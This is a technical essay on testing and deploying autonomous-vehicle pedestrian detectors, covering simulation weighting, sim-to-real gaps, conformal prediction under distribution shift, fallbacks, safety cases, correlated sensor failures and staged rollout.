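| Anything else | 0.99999 | 0.5 | 1.99998 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.00002 / 20,000, or one in two million encounters. Without the weights, it would be 500 / 20,000, or 2.5%. If the hazard appeared at its natural frequency, the team would have to simulate about a billion encounters, 50,000 times as many, to record 500 such failures.

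The zero in the table is much less certain than the 500. A failure in an ordinary encounter has 100,000 times the weight of a failure with the child, so a single ordinary failure would raise the estimate to about one in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate in ordinary encounters is below about one in 3,300. The speed-up therefore applies only to dangers that the team has thought of and staged more often. The estimate leaves out any danger missing from the simulation, however common it is on the road.

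### When the assumed frequency is wrong

Any error in *p*(*x*) carries over in full to the result. If the car's route passes several schools and children actually run out once in 10,000 encounters, the true failure rate is one in 200,000. That is five times the budget of one in a million, although the simulation gave an estimate well below that budget. More simulation runs would not reveal the mistake, because they only give a more precise estimate of how often the car fails once a child has run out.

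The team has to estimate the hazard's frequency from real traffic, and the estimate is rough when the hazard is rare. If the team's camera cars recorded the hazard ten times in a million encounters, the 95% range for its frequency is about 5 to 18 per million. The failure rate could then be anywhere from one in 4.2 million to one in 1.1 million, and the higher rate barely meets the budget.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use crash statistics to estimate how often human drivers make different errors. They give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle for a while, then adjust the chances of different errors until the mix of crashes resembles the real one. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan.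 This close match is not an independent test, because the researchers had tuned the errors to crash statistics. Human drivers may also make different errors around a driverless car, for instance if it brakes unexpectedly.

### An experiment and its successor

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated vehicles around a driverless car to make dangerous manoeuvres, such as cutting in, at chosen moments. Most moments in traffic carry no information about crashes, so they removed those moments from the training data. They weighted each crash by how likely the manoeuvres were in normal traffic.

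Estimating the car's crash rate to within about 30% on a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway took 190 million runs in normal simulated traffic and 91,000 with the trained vehicles, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips on a three-lane highway, the reduction was about 940-fold. The researchers also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision in 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each.

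To validate the method, Feng and colleagues compared 3.15 million runs that included the trained vehicles with 234 million in normal simulated traffic. The car crashed about once in 310 runs with the trained vehicles and once in 6.3 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash, the speeds at impact and the near misses agreed between the two sets of runs. This is good evidence that the weighting works, but not that the traffic was realistic, because both sets used the same model of normal driving.

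In *Part II* (2026), Liu and colleagues applied a similar method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a Michigan test site. Over about 3,500 laps, the simulated car crashed roughly once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position. The developers then fixed the fault.

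A separate set of staged tests covered 14 driving skills, and the system passed six. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it hit pedestrians crossing elsewhere in 79% of runs.

Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true position of every object, so its failures were not perception errors. The results would have been the same even if its detector had been confidently wrong about every pedestrian. They acknowledge this gap and suggest adding simulated sensor data. They also tested a Tesla with its own cameras on the real track, using a dummy child and a dummy vehicle. It passed all ten tests, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

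### What simulated images add and leave out

Testing the pedestrian detector requires simulated images, which can mislead engineers in two ways. The detector may fail because of a flaw in the image, such as a flickering leg or a shadow at the wrong angle, and engineers then look for a defect that does not matter on the road. The detector may also pass because the image lacks something that would have confused it, such as camera noise at night or headlights reflected in wet asphalt. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error a false alarm and the second false confidence. False confidence is more dangerous because a team has little reason to investigate a pass.

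Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both how realistic the sensor data were and how the car behaved. Even reporting several kinds does not necessarily show which differences change a test's result. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reports practitioners' view that a simulator can be adequate for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. They found reflections and physical materials especially hard to reproduce.

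The measured gap between simulation and reality depends on what researchers compare. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared camera images from a simulator with real ones and found a similarity of 0.21, where 1 means identical. A set-up that combined a physical vehicle with virtual elements scored 0.93. But a model can give the same answer for two images that look different to a person, so a team learns more by comparing the model's responses to the images.

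*NeuroNCAP* (2024) did this with scenes reconstructed from recorded drives. Two driving models planned paths about as accurately from the reconstructed images as from the originals. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested a driving model with a generative simulator. When the researchers put recorded frames through the simulation's image processing, the car's planned position four seconds ahead moved by a median of only 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop stayed the same in 99.0% of frames.

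A disagreement in one frame out of 100 is still large compared with a limit of one miss per million encounters, and that 1% may include many of the hardest frames. These comparisons also require a real recording of the scene, so they can show that a simulator reproduces ordinary streets well, but not that it accurately reproduces the scenes the team wanted it for, such as a child at dusk or an overturned lorry.

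Running the same test in several simulators removes some false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as a real defect only if it occurs in all three simulators. This doesn't help with false confidence, because a detector can pass in all three if none of them reproduces reflections on a wet road.

Generative simulators may also share blind spots with the model under test. Suppose both learned from videos in which almost everyone with a bicycle is riding it. If engineers ask the generator for a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, it may produce something closer to a cyclist, which the detector recognises easily. The risk is greatest if both use the same backbone. This is realistic, since *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a generative driving simulator and also examines whether engineers can fine-tune its backbone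 to drive the car.

A team can look for such blind spots by taking labelled photographs in which the detector confidently missed a pedestrian, recreating each scene in the simulator and counting how many of the misses recur. If the detector finds most of the recreated pedestrians, the simulator is leaving out whatever made the real ones hard to detect.

### How well simulated results predict real ones

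*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compares simulated and real failures of a small wheeled robot that steers by camera. The researchers altered the robot's camera images in 60 ways intended to make it leave its track. They tried each alteration twice in simulation and compared both results with what the real robot did.

| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on |
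|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on | 28 | 31 |

When the simulated robot failed, the real one also failed 95% of the time. But when the simulated robot passed, the real one still failed in 28 of 59 comparisons, so a pass in simulation lowered the chance of a real failure only from 72%, the rate across all comparisons, to 47%. The real track had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may explain some of the missed failures, and the researchers had chosen alterations likely to cause trouble, so the exact figures don't carry over to a car. The experiment does support using simulation to find failures and then confirming passes with real tests.

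Tuning a simulator against real tests can make it much better at predicting real performance. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kadian and colleagues, who ran nine navigation models on an indoor robot and in a scanned replica of the same laboratory. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, and nine pairs of models ranked in the wrong order in simulation. Adjusting the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844. A team that tunes its simulator should check the correlation on models left out of the tuning.

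*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compared six versions of a driving model in generated scenes and in real vehicles. The rankings matched for both hazardous lane changes and late braking, with absolute correlations of 0.88 and 0.84. But with only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. A matching ranking can help a team decide which version to test on the road first, but it does not show how often that version will brake late.

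### Correcting many cheap labels with a few real ones

If a team can get some real labels, it can use them to measure the error in its simulated results and correct for it. The method, prediction-powered inference, also works when a machine has labelled real images. Its estimator has two parts:

estimate = average of all *N* cheap labels + average of (real label − cheap label) over *n* cases with both

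Suppose a team has 100,000 recorded encounters from a new city, and a large vision-language model labels whether the detector missed the pedestrian in each. It marks 3.0% as misses. Human annotators then label 1,000 encounters chosen at random and find 40 misses (4.0%), while the model had marked 26 (2.6%) in the same sample. The correction is 4.0 − 2.6 = 1.4 percentage points, so the estimated miss rate is 3.0 + 1.4 = 4.4%.

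The combined estimate is also more precise than the human labels alone. If 18 of the misses were found only by the annotators and 4 only by the model, the combined estimate's 95% range is 4.4% plus or minus 0.9 points. The 1,000 human labels alone give 4.0% plus or minus 1.2 points. Matching the combined precision without the model would take about 1,700 human labels.

The correction works even if the vision-language model's labels are bad. If the model failed on the same cases as the detector and marked no misses, the estimate would be 0 + 4.0 = 4.0%, the same as from the human labels alone.

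This protection depends on choosing the real cases at random. A hospital might correct machine labels using biopsy results, but doctors usually order biopsies for patients whose scans look suspicious. The correction would then leave out cancers that both the doctors and the machine missed.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a robot arm that picks up objects. In one test, the researchers combined 60 paired real and simulated results with up to 700 additional simulations. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than 25%. With another model and a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was more than 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about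 zero and simulation gave no benefit.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a closely related method to driving, one that also adjusts the weight given to simulated results. With unlimited simulations, the method can reduce the variance of an estimate by at most the square of the correlation between simulated and real results, which is 81% for a correlation of 0.9 but only 25% for 0.5. To estimate a car's average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, the study combined 138 real drives, each with a simulated counterpart, with 781 further simulations. The estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. The correlation was 0.995, probably because the simulator had reconstructed the same drives. For a walking robot, where the correlation was 0.07, the basic method hardly helped.

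*X4Val* (2026) applies a related idea to a driving model in a new country, treating Germany as a place where the model has had little testing. It uses representations of the camera images, along with the car's speed and acceleration, to help estimate the model's average error there.

These methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues note that an average can hide rare but serious failures. If the detector misses one pedestrian in a million, 1,000 human-labelled encounters will almost certainly contain no miss. The human labels would then be no help in checking whether the cheap labels catch misses.

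## Letting the model abstain, and what the fallback must do

A team that can't show that a detector is reliable everywhere may still get approval to use it only in cases where it seems reliable. The detector abstains (gives no answer) whenever its confidence is below a threshold, and a fallback takes over. How safe this is depends on how many of the detector's errors have confidence below the threshold and on what the fallback can do in the time available.

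### Coverage and selective risk

Researchers call this arrangement selective prediction. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe it as a pair of functions. One gives an answer, and the other gives that answer a score, such as its confidence. Two figures describe the result at a given threshold:

coverage = answers used / all inputs

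selective risk = wrong answers used / answers used

The table sorts ten invented answers by confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the team sets the threshold at that answer's confidence.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | right | 10% | 0% |
| 98% | wrong | 20% | 50% |
| 97% | right | 30% | 33% |
| 95% | right | 40% | 25% |
| 92% | right | 50% | 20% |
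| 88% | right | 60% | 17% |
| 80% | right | 70% | 14% |
| 74% | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 66% | right | 90% | 22% |
| 55% | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Raising the threshold from 55% to 80% sends three answers to the fallback, two of them wrong, and cuts the selective risk from 30% to 14%. Raising it further increases the risk, because it discards right answers and keeps the remaining wrong answer, which has 98% confidence. If all seven right answers had ranked above the three wrong ones, the system could have used 70% of its answers without an error. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap.

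With more data, confident errors still limit how low the selective risk can go. Suppose that people pushing bicycles make up 0.5% of pedestrians, and that a detector misses all of them but detects everyone else, with the same distribution of confidence in both cases. A stricter threshold then discards misses and correct detections at the same rate, so the selective risk stays at about 0.5%. The rate of unguarded misses is coverage times selective risk, so it falls as the car uses fewer answers. But to reduce it to one in a million, the team would have to cut coverage to 0.02%, and the fallback would have to handle 4,999 of every 5,000 pedestrians.

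Recalibration hardly reduces the gap, because it mostly keeps the answers in the same order. Temperature scaling can change that order slightly when there are more than two possible labels, but in Rabanser and Papernot's tests on small photographs, it improved calibration and left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changed which answers ranked highest. The gap grew when the researchers damaged the photographs and when they tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a new hospital.

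For some vision-language models, uncertainty scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Mammen and colleagues scored the uncertainty of five models with a method that accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer. On the French driving theory questions, the AUROC of this score was between 0.49 and 0.57, so a threshold would discard right answers nearly as often as wrong ones. The score did better on questions about objects and directions, but glare cut LLaVA-OneVision's AUROC on those questions from 0.65 to 0.52, which would have made a threshold that worked on clear images almost useless.

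### Choosing a threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. It gives a set of answers, rather than just one, that should include the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose the team wants a rate of 95% and has 199 labelled patches that it did not use for training.

1. For each patch, the team computes a score: 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. A confident right answer might score 0.02 and a confident miss 0.98.
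2. It sorts the 199 scores from lowest to highest.
3. It calculates a position in this list, *k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up. Here *n* is 199 and *α* is the accepted error rate of 5%, so *k* = 200 × 0.95 = 190.
4. The 190th score becomes the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.70.
5. For each new patch, the set includes every label that would score 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

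If the detector gives a new patch a 97% chance of showing a pedestrian, the set contains only "pedestrian" and the car acts on it. At 55%, the set contains both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", so the car abstains. With this cut-off, it abstains whenever the probability is between 30% and 70%.

The guarantee requires the 199 patches and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 200 is equally likely. Random draws from the same streets meet this condition. The new patch's score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it has a 190 in 200 chance of being among the lowest 190. This holds even for a poor detector, but its cut-off is higher and more of its sets contain both labels.

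### What the 95% leaves out

"Coverage" means something different in conformal prediction than in selective prediction. In conformal prediction, it is the share of sets that contain the right label, including the sets on which the car abstains. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so all the errors are in the sets on which the car acts. If 40 of 100 patches get both labels and five sets are wrong, the car acts on 60 answers, and 8.3% of those are wrong.

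The guarantee is also an average over all patches. If only 5% of patches show pedestrians, the detector could leave "pedestrian" out of the set for every one of them and still reach 95% coverage. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, where a model that has memorised 90% of the cases it will be given can reach 90% coverage while failing on every new case.

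The team can calibrate on pedestrians alone, which gives 95% coverage for pedestrians on average, but not necessarily for those at night or those pushing bicycles. Zhou and colleagues note that a guarantee for every input generally requires strong assumptions or sets too large to be useful. Strict budgets also need as much data as before. To guarantee one miss per million, the team needs at least 999,999 labelled pedestrians. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n*, and every set has to contain both labels.

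After a shift in the data, the guarantee no longer holds and coverage can fall sharply. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) describes a model that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. The researchers calibrated its 90% regions on simulated images, and on other simulated images the regions contained the true value 88–91% of the time. For one version of the model, the orientation regions contained the true value in only 21–27% of real images under one kind of lighting and 9–13% under another. In driving, *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists changes in weather, lighting and sensors that can violate the assumption behind the guarantee.

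### Attempts to repair the guarantee after a shift

Without labels from the target setting, any repair has to assume something about the shift. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proves that a method that guarantees coverage for every possible shift must, in the worst case, return sets that contain, on average, at least (1 − *α*) times the number of possible labels. For two labels and a 95% target, that is at least 1.9 labels per set on average, so the car would have to abstain on at least 90% of patches.

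One recent repair, Conf-OT, aligns the scores of unlabelled target images with those of the labelled source images. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested it on CLIP and two similar models. They calibrated the models for 90% coverage on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, then tested them on sketches of the same kinds. Average coverage fell to about 86%, and Conf-OT brought it back to 89–90% for all three models.

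But coverage for the worst kind of object was 0% both before and after the repair, so the sets for that kind never included the right label. Before the repair, 10–12% of kinds had coverage below 70%, whereas chance alone would put almost none that low. None of Sharma and Dutta's measurements of the source photographs predicted well which kinds would fail. If the worst kind were people in wheelchairs, a car maker could see 90% coverage overall in the new city and have no warning of this failure.

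Abstaining more often did not solve the problem either. When CLIP abstained on every sketch whose set had more than five labels, it kept 47% of the sketches, and 88% of their sets contained the right label. Labeled examples from the target setting helped more, but even with 15 for each kind of object, or 15,000 in all, only about 53% of the sets for the worst kind contained the right label.

Other methods assume the shift is no larger than a stated amount. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), one such method kept its guarantee under mild to moderate image damage, with a median set size of 6.8 labels out of 1,000. All the methods in that comparison got worse as the damage increased.

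Zhou and colleagues instead use a small labelled sample from the target setting. Part of it trains an audit model, which predicts when the original model will be wrong, and the rest sets the cut-off. They tested this on tissue images, 10% of which came from a new hospital, using 200 to 2,000 labels. Standard conformal prediction reached 90% coverage on average but fell short on the images where the original model was least reliable. The audit model raised coverage on those images and kept the prediction sets about the same size. The method may work poorly with very few labels, because the team has to split them between training and calibration. Still, a hospital that can label several hundred of its own images has a better option than one that relies on unlabelled images alone.

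### Teaching a model to abstain

A team can also train a model to abstain when an image doesn't contain enough evidence. Nguyen tested this with DriveAnswer, a set of 20,151 driving questions. Each question comes in two versions with the same wording and true answer. One version includes enough images to answer the question, while the other lacks some of the necessary evidence, so the model should abstain. For example, a model can tell whether a van is moving from several frames but not from one. In about 60% of the versions with too little evidence, every object in the question is still visible.

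The strictest score requires the model to answer correctly when there is enough evidence, abstain when there is too little, and draw a box around every relevant object. The table gives results for 2,830 test questions. "Both right" means the model answered correctly in one version of a question and abstained in the other.

| Model and fine-tuning | Correct with enough evidence | Answered with too little | Both right | Both right and evidence located |
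|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, none | 67.3% | 30.4% | 44.4% | 21.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B, answering and abstaining | 81.5% | 0.4% | 81.2% | 42.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B, also locating evidence and comparing versions | 82.9% | 0.6% | 82.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, none | 54.8% | 50.7% | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, also locating evidence and comparing versions | 83.4% | 1.8% | 82.1% | 62.8% |

Gemma scored highest of the five models tested without fine-tuning. Accuracy alone would have hidden some severe failures. Qwen answered 83% of the questions about motion correctly when it had several frames, but when it had too few, it still answered 98% of them instead of abstaining. On a separate set of 161 questions about whether the car should proceed, slow down or stop, four of the five models never abstained when evidence was missing.

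Fine-tuning the models on when to abstain nearly eliminated answers given without enough evidence, but the models needed separate training to locate the evidence. The fully fine-tuned Gemma had learned to abstain when evidence was missing, but not when it was misreading the evidence it had. With enough evidence, it was right 82.9% of the time and abstained 2.4% of the time, so it answered about 15% of the questions wrongly. On questions about where objects were in relation to lanes and crossings, about 42% of its responses were wrong answers.

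The training and test scenes were different but all came from nuScenes, and the same rules determined what to remove for each type of question. A fine-tuned model could therefore learn to abstain whenever a question about motion comes with a single frame, without judging what the frame shows. A dirty lens or a van parked in front of a child removes evidence without changing the number of frames. Before relying on this kind of training, a team should test the model on kinds of missing evidence that were not in the training data.

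### What a car can do after the model abstains

A chatbot can abstain by saying "I don't know", but a moving car still needs a fallback action. At 35 miles per hour, braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes about five seconds and 41 metres. At 65 miles per hour, it takes about ten seconds and 140 metres, and a car stopped in a freeway lane is itself a hazard. A car at 35 miles per hour covers 156 metres in ten seconds, so a remote operator who takes that long to reply can't help it avoid a pedestrian 40 metres ahead.

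The car therefore has to respond first, and it can do so gradually. It can slow down and check its radar or lidar as soon as confidence drops, then pull over if confidence stays low. Slowing from 35 to 20 miles per hour shortens the braking distance from 41 to 13 metres, which gives the detector more frames of the same object before the car has to decide what to do. Remote operators are more useful once the car is slow or stationary, for instance to decide whether it may pass a blocked lane. The car also needs a safe default in case nobody replies.

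The team should measure how well the fallback works on the inputs that trigger it. A radar system that detects 99% of all pedestrians may do much worse on the ones who cause the camera model to abstain, such as people partly hidden by parked cars. If it detects only 80% of those pedestrians, the car fails to respond to one in five of them.

### The price of more alarms

A team can set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* calls this number *λ*. Suppose a detector has drawn a box that has probability *p* of containing a real object. Ignoring the box has an expected cost of *λ* × *p*, and reacting to it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The car should react when *λp* is at least 1 − *p*, which gives

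*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *λ*)

If one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the car should react to any box whose probability *p* of being real is at least 1%. This works only if *p* is calibrated for the conditions the car is driving in.

The same paper shows that a strict limit on misses can lead to many false alarms. The researchers used a conformal method to set a detector's threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, it missed 28–36%. Separate thresholds for night-time conditions brought the misses back within 20%, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car could not brake for all of them, so a team in this position needs a better detector or another sensor, or has to exclude night driving from the operating conditions.

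False alarms use up a human reviewer's time too. The paper describes earlier research on a detector of lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, that was set to miss at most 10% of nodules. When the test counted only nodules that at least three expert readers had marked, the detector produced 2.25 false alarms per scan. When the test included nodules on which fewer readers agreed, it produced 118. If a radiologist reads 60 scans a day and spends five seconds on each false alarm, false alarms take about 11 minutes a day at the first rate and nearly ten hours at the second. Long before they take that much time, the radiologist may start dismissing alarms without looking closely, and the review then no longer works as a fallback.

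### How many reviewers a fleet needs

Remote operators can become overloaded in the same way. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a recalled fleet of 4,488 cars. Suppose each car in such a fleet drives 200 miles a day, has to slow down or stop for one pedestrian per mile, and asks a human for help in 1% of these encounters. The fleet then sends 4,488 × 200 × 0.01 = 8,976 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, they take about 75 hours of work, enough to keep three people busy around the clock. If the cars asked for help in 10% of encounters, the work would take 31 people.

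Abstentions tend to cluster, because the same fog or darkness affects many cars at once. Ten operators on duty can therefore fall behind, even if they seem more than enough for the 1% rate. If 1,000 cars each send a request within a few minutes, ten operators need 50 minutes to answer them all.

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that stopped in place and caused traffic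 jams. Waymo said it would improve how its software handles power failures.

According to commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Operators may need to move particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles each car's request separately. Waiting for a human is cautious for one car, but hundreds of waiting cars can block a street that an ambulance needs.

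A team should therefore staff for the worst hour rather than the average day. It can run recordings from a storm or power failure through the model, count the requests the whole fleet would have sent, and calculate how long the last car would have waited for an answer.

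## Combining the evidence into a decision to deploy

Once a team has measured its detector and planned a fallback, it can approve the detector, reject it, approve it for fewer operating conditions, run it silently alongside the system already in the car, or release it to a few cars at a time. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to recheck the main risks at every go/no-go decision. It also advises them to record which safeguards they considered and the reasons for their choices.

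### Four possible decisions

Rejecting the detector makes sense when the evidence indicates that it far exceeds its error budget and the team has no easy way to fix it. If most failures happen in conditions that the car can recognise, such as heavy rain, the team can exclude those conditions and approve the detector for the rest.

Silent running suits a detector that has been tested too little, rather than one that has performed badly in tests. The new detector processes live images and engineers record its answers, while the existing system or a human driver controls the car. If 100 cars each drive 200 miles a day and meet one pedestrian per mile, they pass three million pedestrians in 150 days without exposing anyone to the new detector's errors. A hospital can also run new software in the background while radiologists report as usual. The radiologists never see its answers, so it can't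 make them overlook cancers as the breast-screening software did.

Silent running doesn't produce labels, though. Engineers can review the cases where the new detector and the existing system disagree, or where a human driver braked for something the detector did not report. If both systems miss the same pedestrians, nobody reviews those cases unless a human driver braked. Silent running also can't show how other drivers would respond when the new detector triggers braking.

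In a staged release, the detector controls a few cars in places where an error is least likely to kill. The team expands the fleet only while the results stay within limits it set in advance.

The car maker does not have all the information it needs for these decisions. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each organisation do the risk assessments for which it has much better information than others. The car maker knows its streets, sensors and fallback, while the backbone supplier knows the pretraining data and may know which other safety products use the same backbone. The supplier's knowledge matters because correlated failures across high-stakes uses are among the possible causes of severe harm that Barrett and colleagues list.

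### What a safety case contains

A safety case sets out the reasons for a decision clearly enough for other people to challenge them. It starts with a claim specific enough to be shown false, such as that the car fails to respond to at most one pedestrian in a million encounters on mapped streets in the new city, at up to 35 miles per hour and in dry weather or light rain. "The detector is reliable" would be too vague. The argument splits the claim into smaller ones and explains why they would together make it true. Each smaller claim needs evidence.

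A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case. It may contradict a claim, as a missed pedestrian would, or show that the evidence is faulty. It may also show that the evidence, though sound, no longer supports the claim. The table gives an example for a car with a camera detector and lidar.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The detector confidently misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 | 3,000 random labelled encounters in the new city without a confident miss | Annotators started from the detector's own boxes and overlooked the same people |
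| Lidar misses at most one in 1,000 of the pedestrians that the detector misses | 3,000 random encounters without a lidar miss | The detector and lidar fail in the same conditions |
| The car recognises heavy rain and stops driving in it | Recordings of 100 downpours | The recordings come from cars with a different rain sensor |
| The car stops in time once either sensor detects someone | Braking tests on a track | The team tested only on dry asphalt |

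The team should look for defeaters itself and record how it ruled each one out. A case with only favourable evidence can look just as convincing for an unsafe car as for a safe one. An assessor who asked what could defeat Uber's reliance on its operator in Tempe would probably have realised that the operator might not be watching the road.

### A detector moves to a new city

Suppose a company wants to use a pedestrian detector in a new city and will accept at most one unguarded miss per million encounters. It has three candidate detectors built on different backbones. It also has labelled images from California and unlabelled recordings from the new city. The company predicts each candidate's accuracy with two of the label-free methods, thresholded confidence and agreement between models.

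| Candidate | Accuracy in California | Predicted from confidence | Predicted from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.1% | 97.8% | 97.1% |
| B | 99.0% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| C | 99.2% | 88.5% | 86.9% |

The company can reasonably drop C, although it did best in California. Even if both of C's estimates were five percentage points too low, C would still rank below the others. The estimates could be off by more than that, but dropping a good detector would only cost the company money, and it can check by labeling 60 encounters.

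The estimates aren't enough to choose between A and B, because the two methods rank them differently and the gap between A and B is smaller than the methods' usual errors.

The estimates also can't justify approving either one. Even an average error of 0.3 percentage points, which such methods achieve only on the easiest shifts, is 3,000 answers per million, or 3,000 times the budget. And the estimates measure accuracy across all answers, not the rate of unguarded misses. If A is exactly 97.8% accurate, it gives 22,000 wrong answers per million, but that figure doesn't show how many of them are confident misses.

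The company therefore pays annotators to label 3,000 random encounters. B confidently misses 12 pedestrians and A misses none, so the company chooses A. By the 3/*n* rule, A's rate of confident misses is probably no higher than one in 1,000. Testing two candidates weakens this conclusion slightly. If both had a true rate of exactly one in 1,000, the chance of at least one having no confident misses in the sample would be nearly 10%, compared with 5% for a single candidate.

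A is still up to 1,000 times over the budget on its own, so the rest of the case depends on lidar.

### When two sensors fail together

If lidar also misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the two sensors fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million, which is exactly the budget. The rate will be higher if the same conditions are hard for both sensors.

Suppose that heavy rain accounts for 1% of encounters. It blurs the camera image and scatters the lidar's light.

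| Condition | Share of encounters | Detector misses | Lidar misses | Missed by both, per million encounters overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry or light rain | 99% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| Heavy rain | 1% | 5% | 5% | 25 |
| All | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 25 |

Each sensor misses 0.1% of pedestrians overall, as the company assumed. Within each kind of weather, the sensors even fail independently. Yet the car misses 25 times as many pedestrians as the budget allows, because most of each sensor's risk falls in the same 1% of encounters. In general,

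share missed by both = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + covariance

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the overall miss rates, and the sensors are assumed to fail independently within each condition. The covariance measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together across conditions. In this example, *p*₁ × *p*₂ is about one in a million, and the covariance adds the other 24 in a million.

A third sensor with the same weakness would cut the rate to about 1.25 per million, which is still over budget. Multiplying three rates of 0.1% would wrongly give one in a billion.

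The labelled sample could easily fail to reveal the problem. If the company recorded its 3,000 encounters in a dry month, the detector's miss rate would be 0.05%, giving it a 22% chance of passing without a miss.

Once the company knows about the rain, it can exclude heavy rain from the operating conditions. The miss rate then falls to about 0.25 per million, if the car always recognises heavy rain. If the car failed to recognise it 10% of the time, those failures would add 2.5 misses per million and exceed the budget again. To stay within the budget, the car has to recognise heavy rain at least 97% of the time. About 100 separate downpours without a failure would support that figure, and the company can record them in other cities.

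Rain is an obvious reason the camera and lidar might fail together, but there are others. One splash of mud can cover both, and they may share a power supply or the software that combines their data. If annotators marked pedestrians in the lidar data by looking at the camera images, both systems learned from labels that omit the people hardest to see on camera. The company can test only for the shared causes it has thought of, so some doubt about shared failures remains when it deploys the first cars.

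### Deploying in stages

A staged release can limit the harm if that doubt turns out to be justified. Suppose the cars first complete 300,000 encounters with a safety driver and without an unguarded miss. The 3/*n* rule then puts the miss rate below about one in 100,000, which is still ten times the budget. If the next stage, without a driver, has *m* encounters after *n* clean ones, the number of misses to expect at the highest rate not yet ruled out is

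3 × *m* / *n*

In this bad case, the next 100,000 encounters would therefore produce about one miss. If each stage is a third as large as all the earlier testing combined, the limit stays at one miss per stage, and the company needs eight stages to reach three million encounters. If each stage doubles the total instead, the company needs only four stages but risks about three misses in each.

The company should also decide in advance when to stop using the detector. If the true rate of unguarded misses is exactly one in a million encounters, the chance of at least one in 100,000 encounters is about 10%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5%. One miss is a reason to pause and investigate. After two, the company should withdraw the detector, because the claim in the safety case is almost certainly false.

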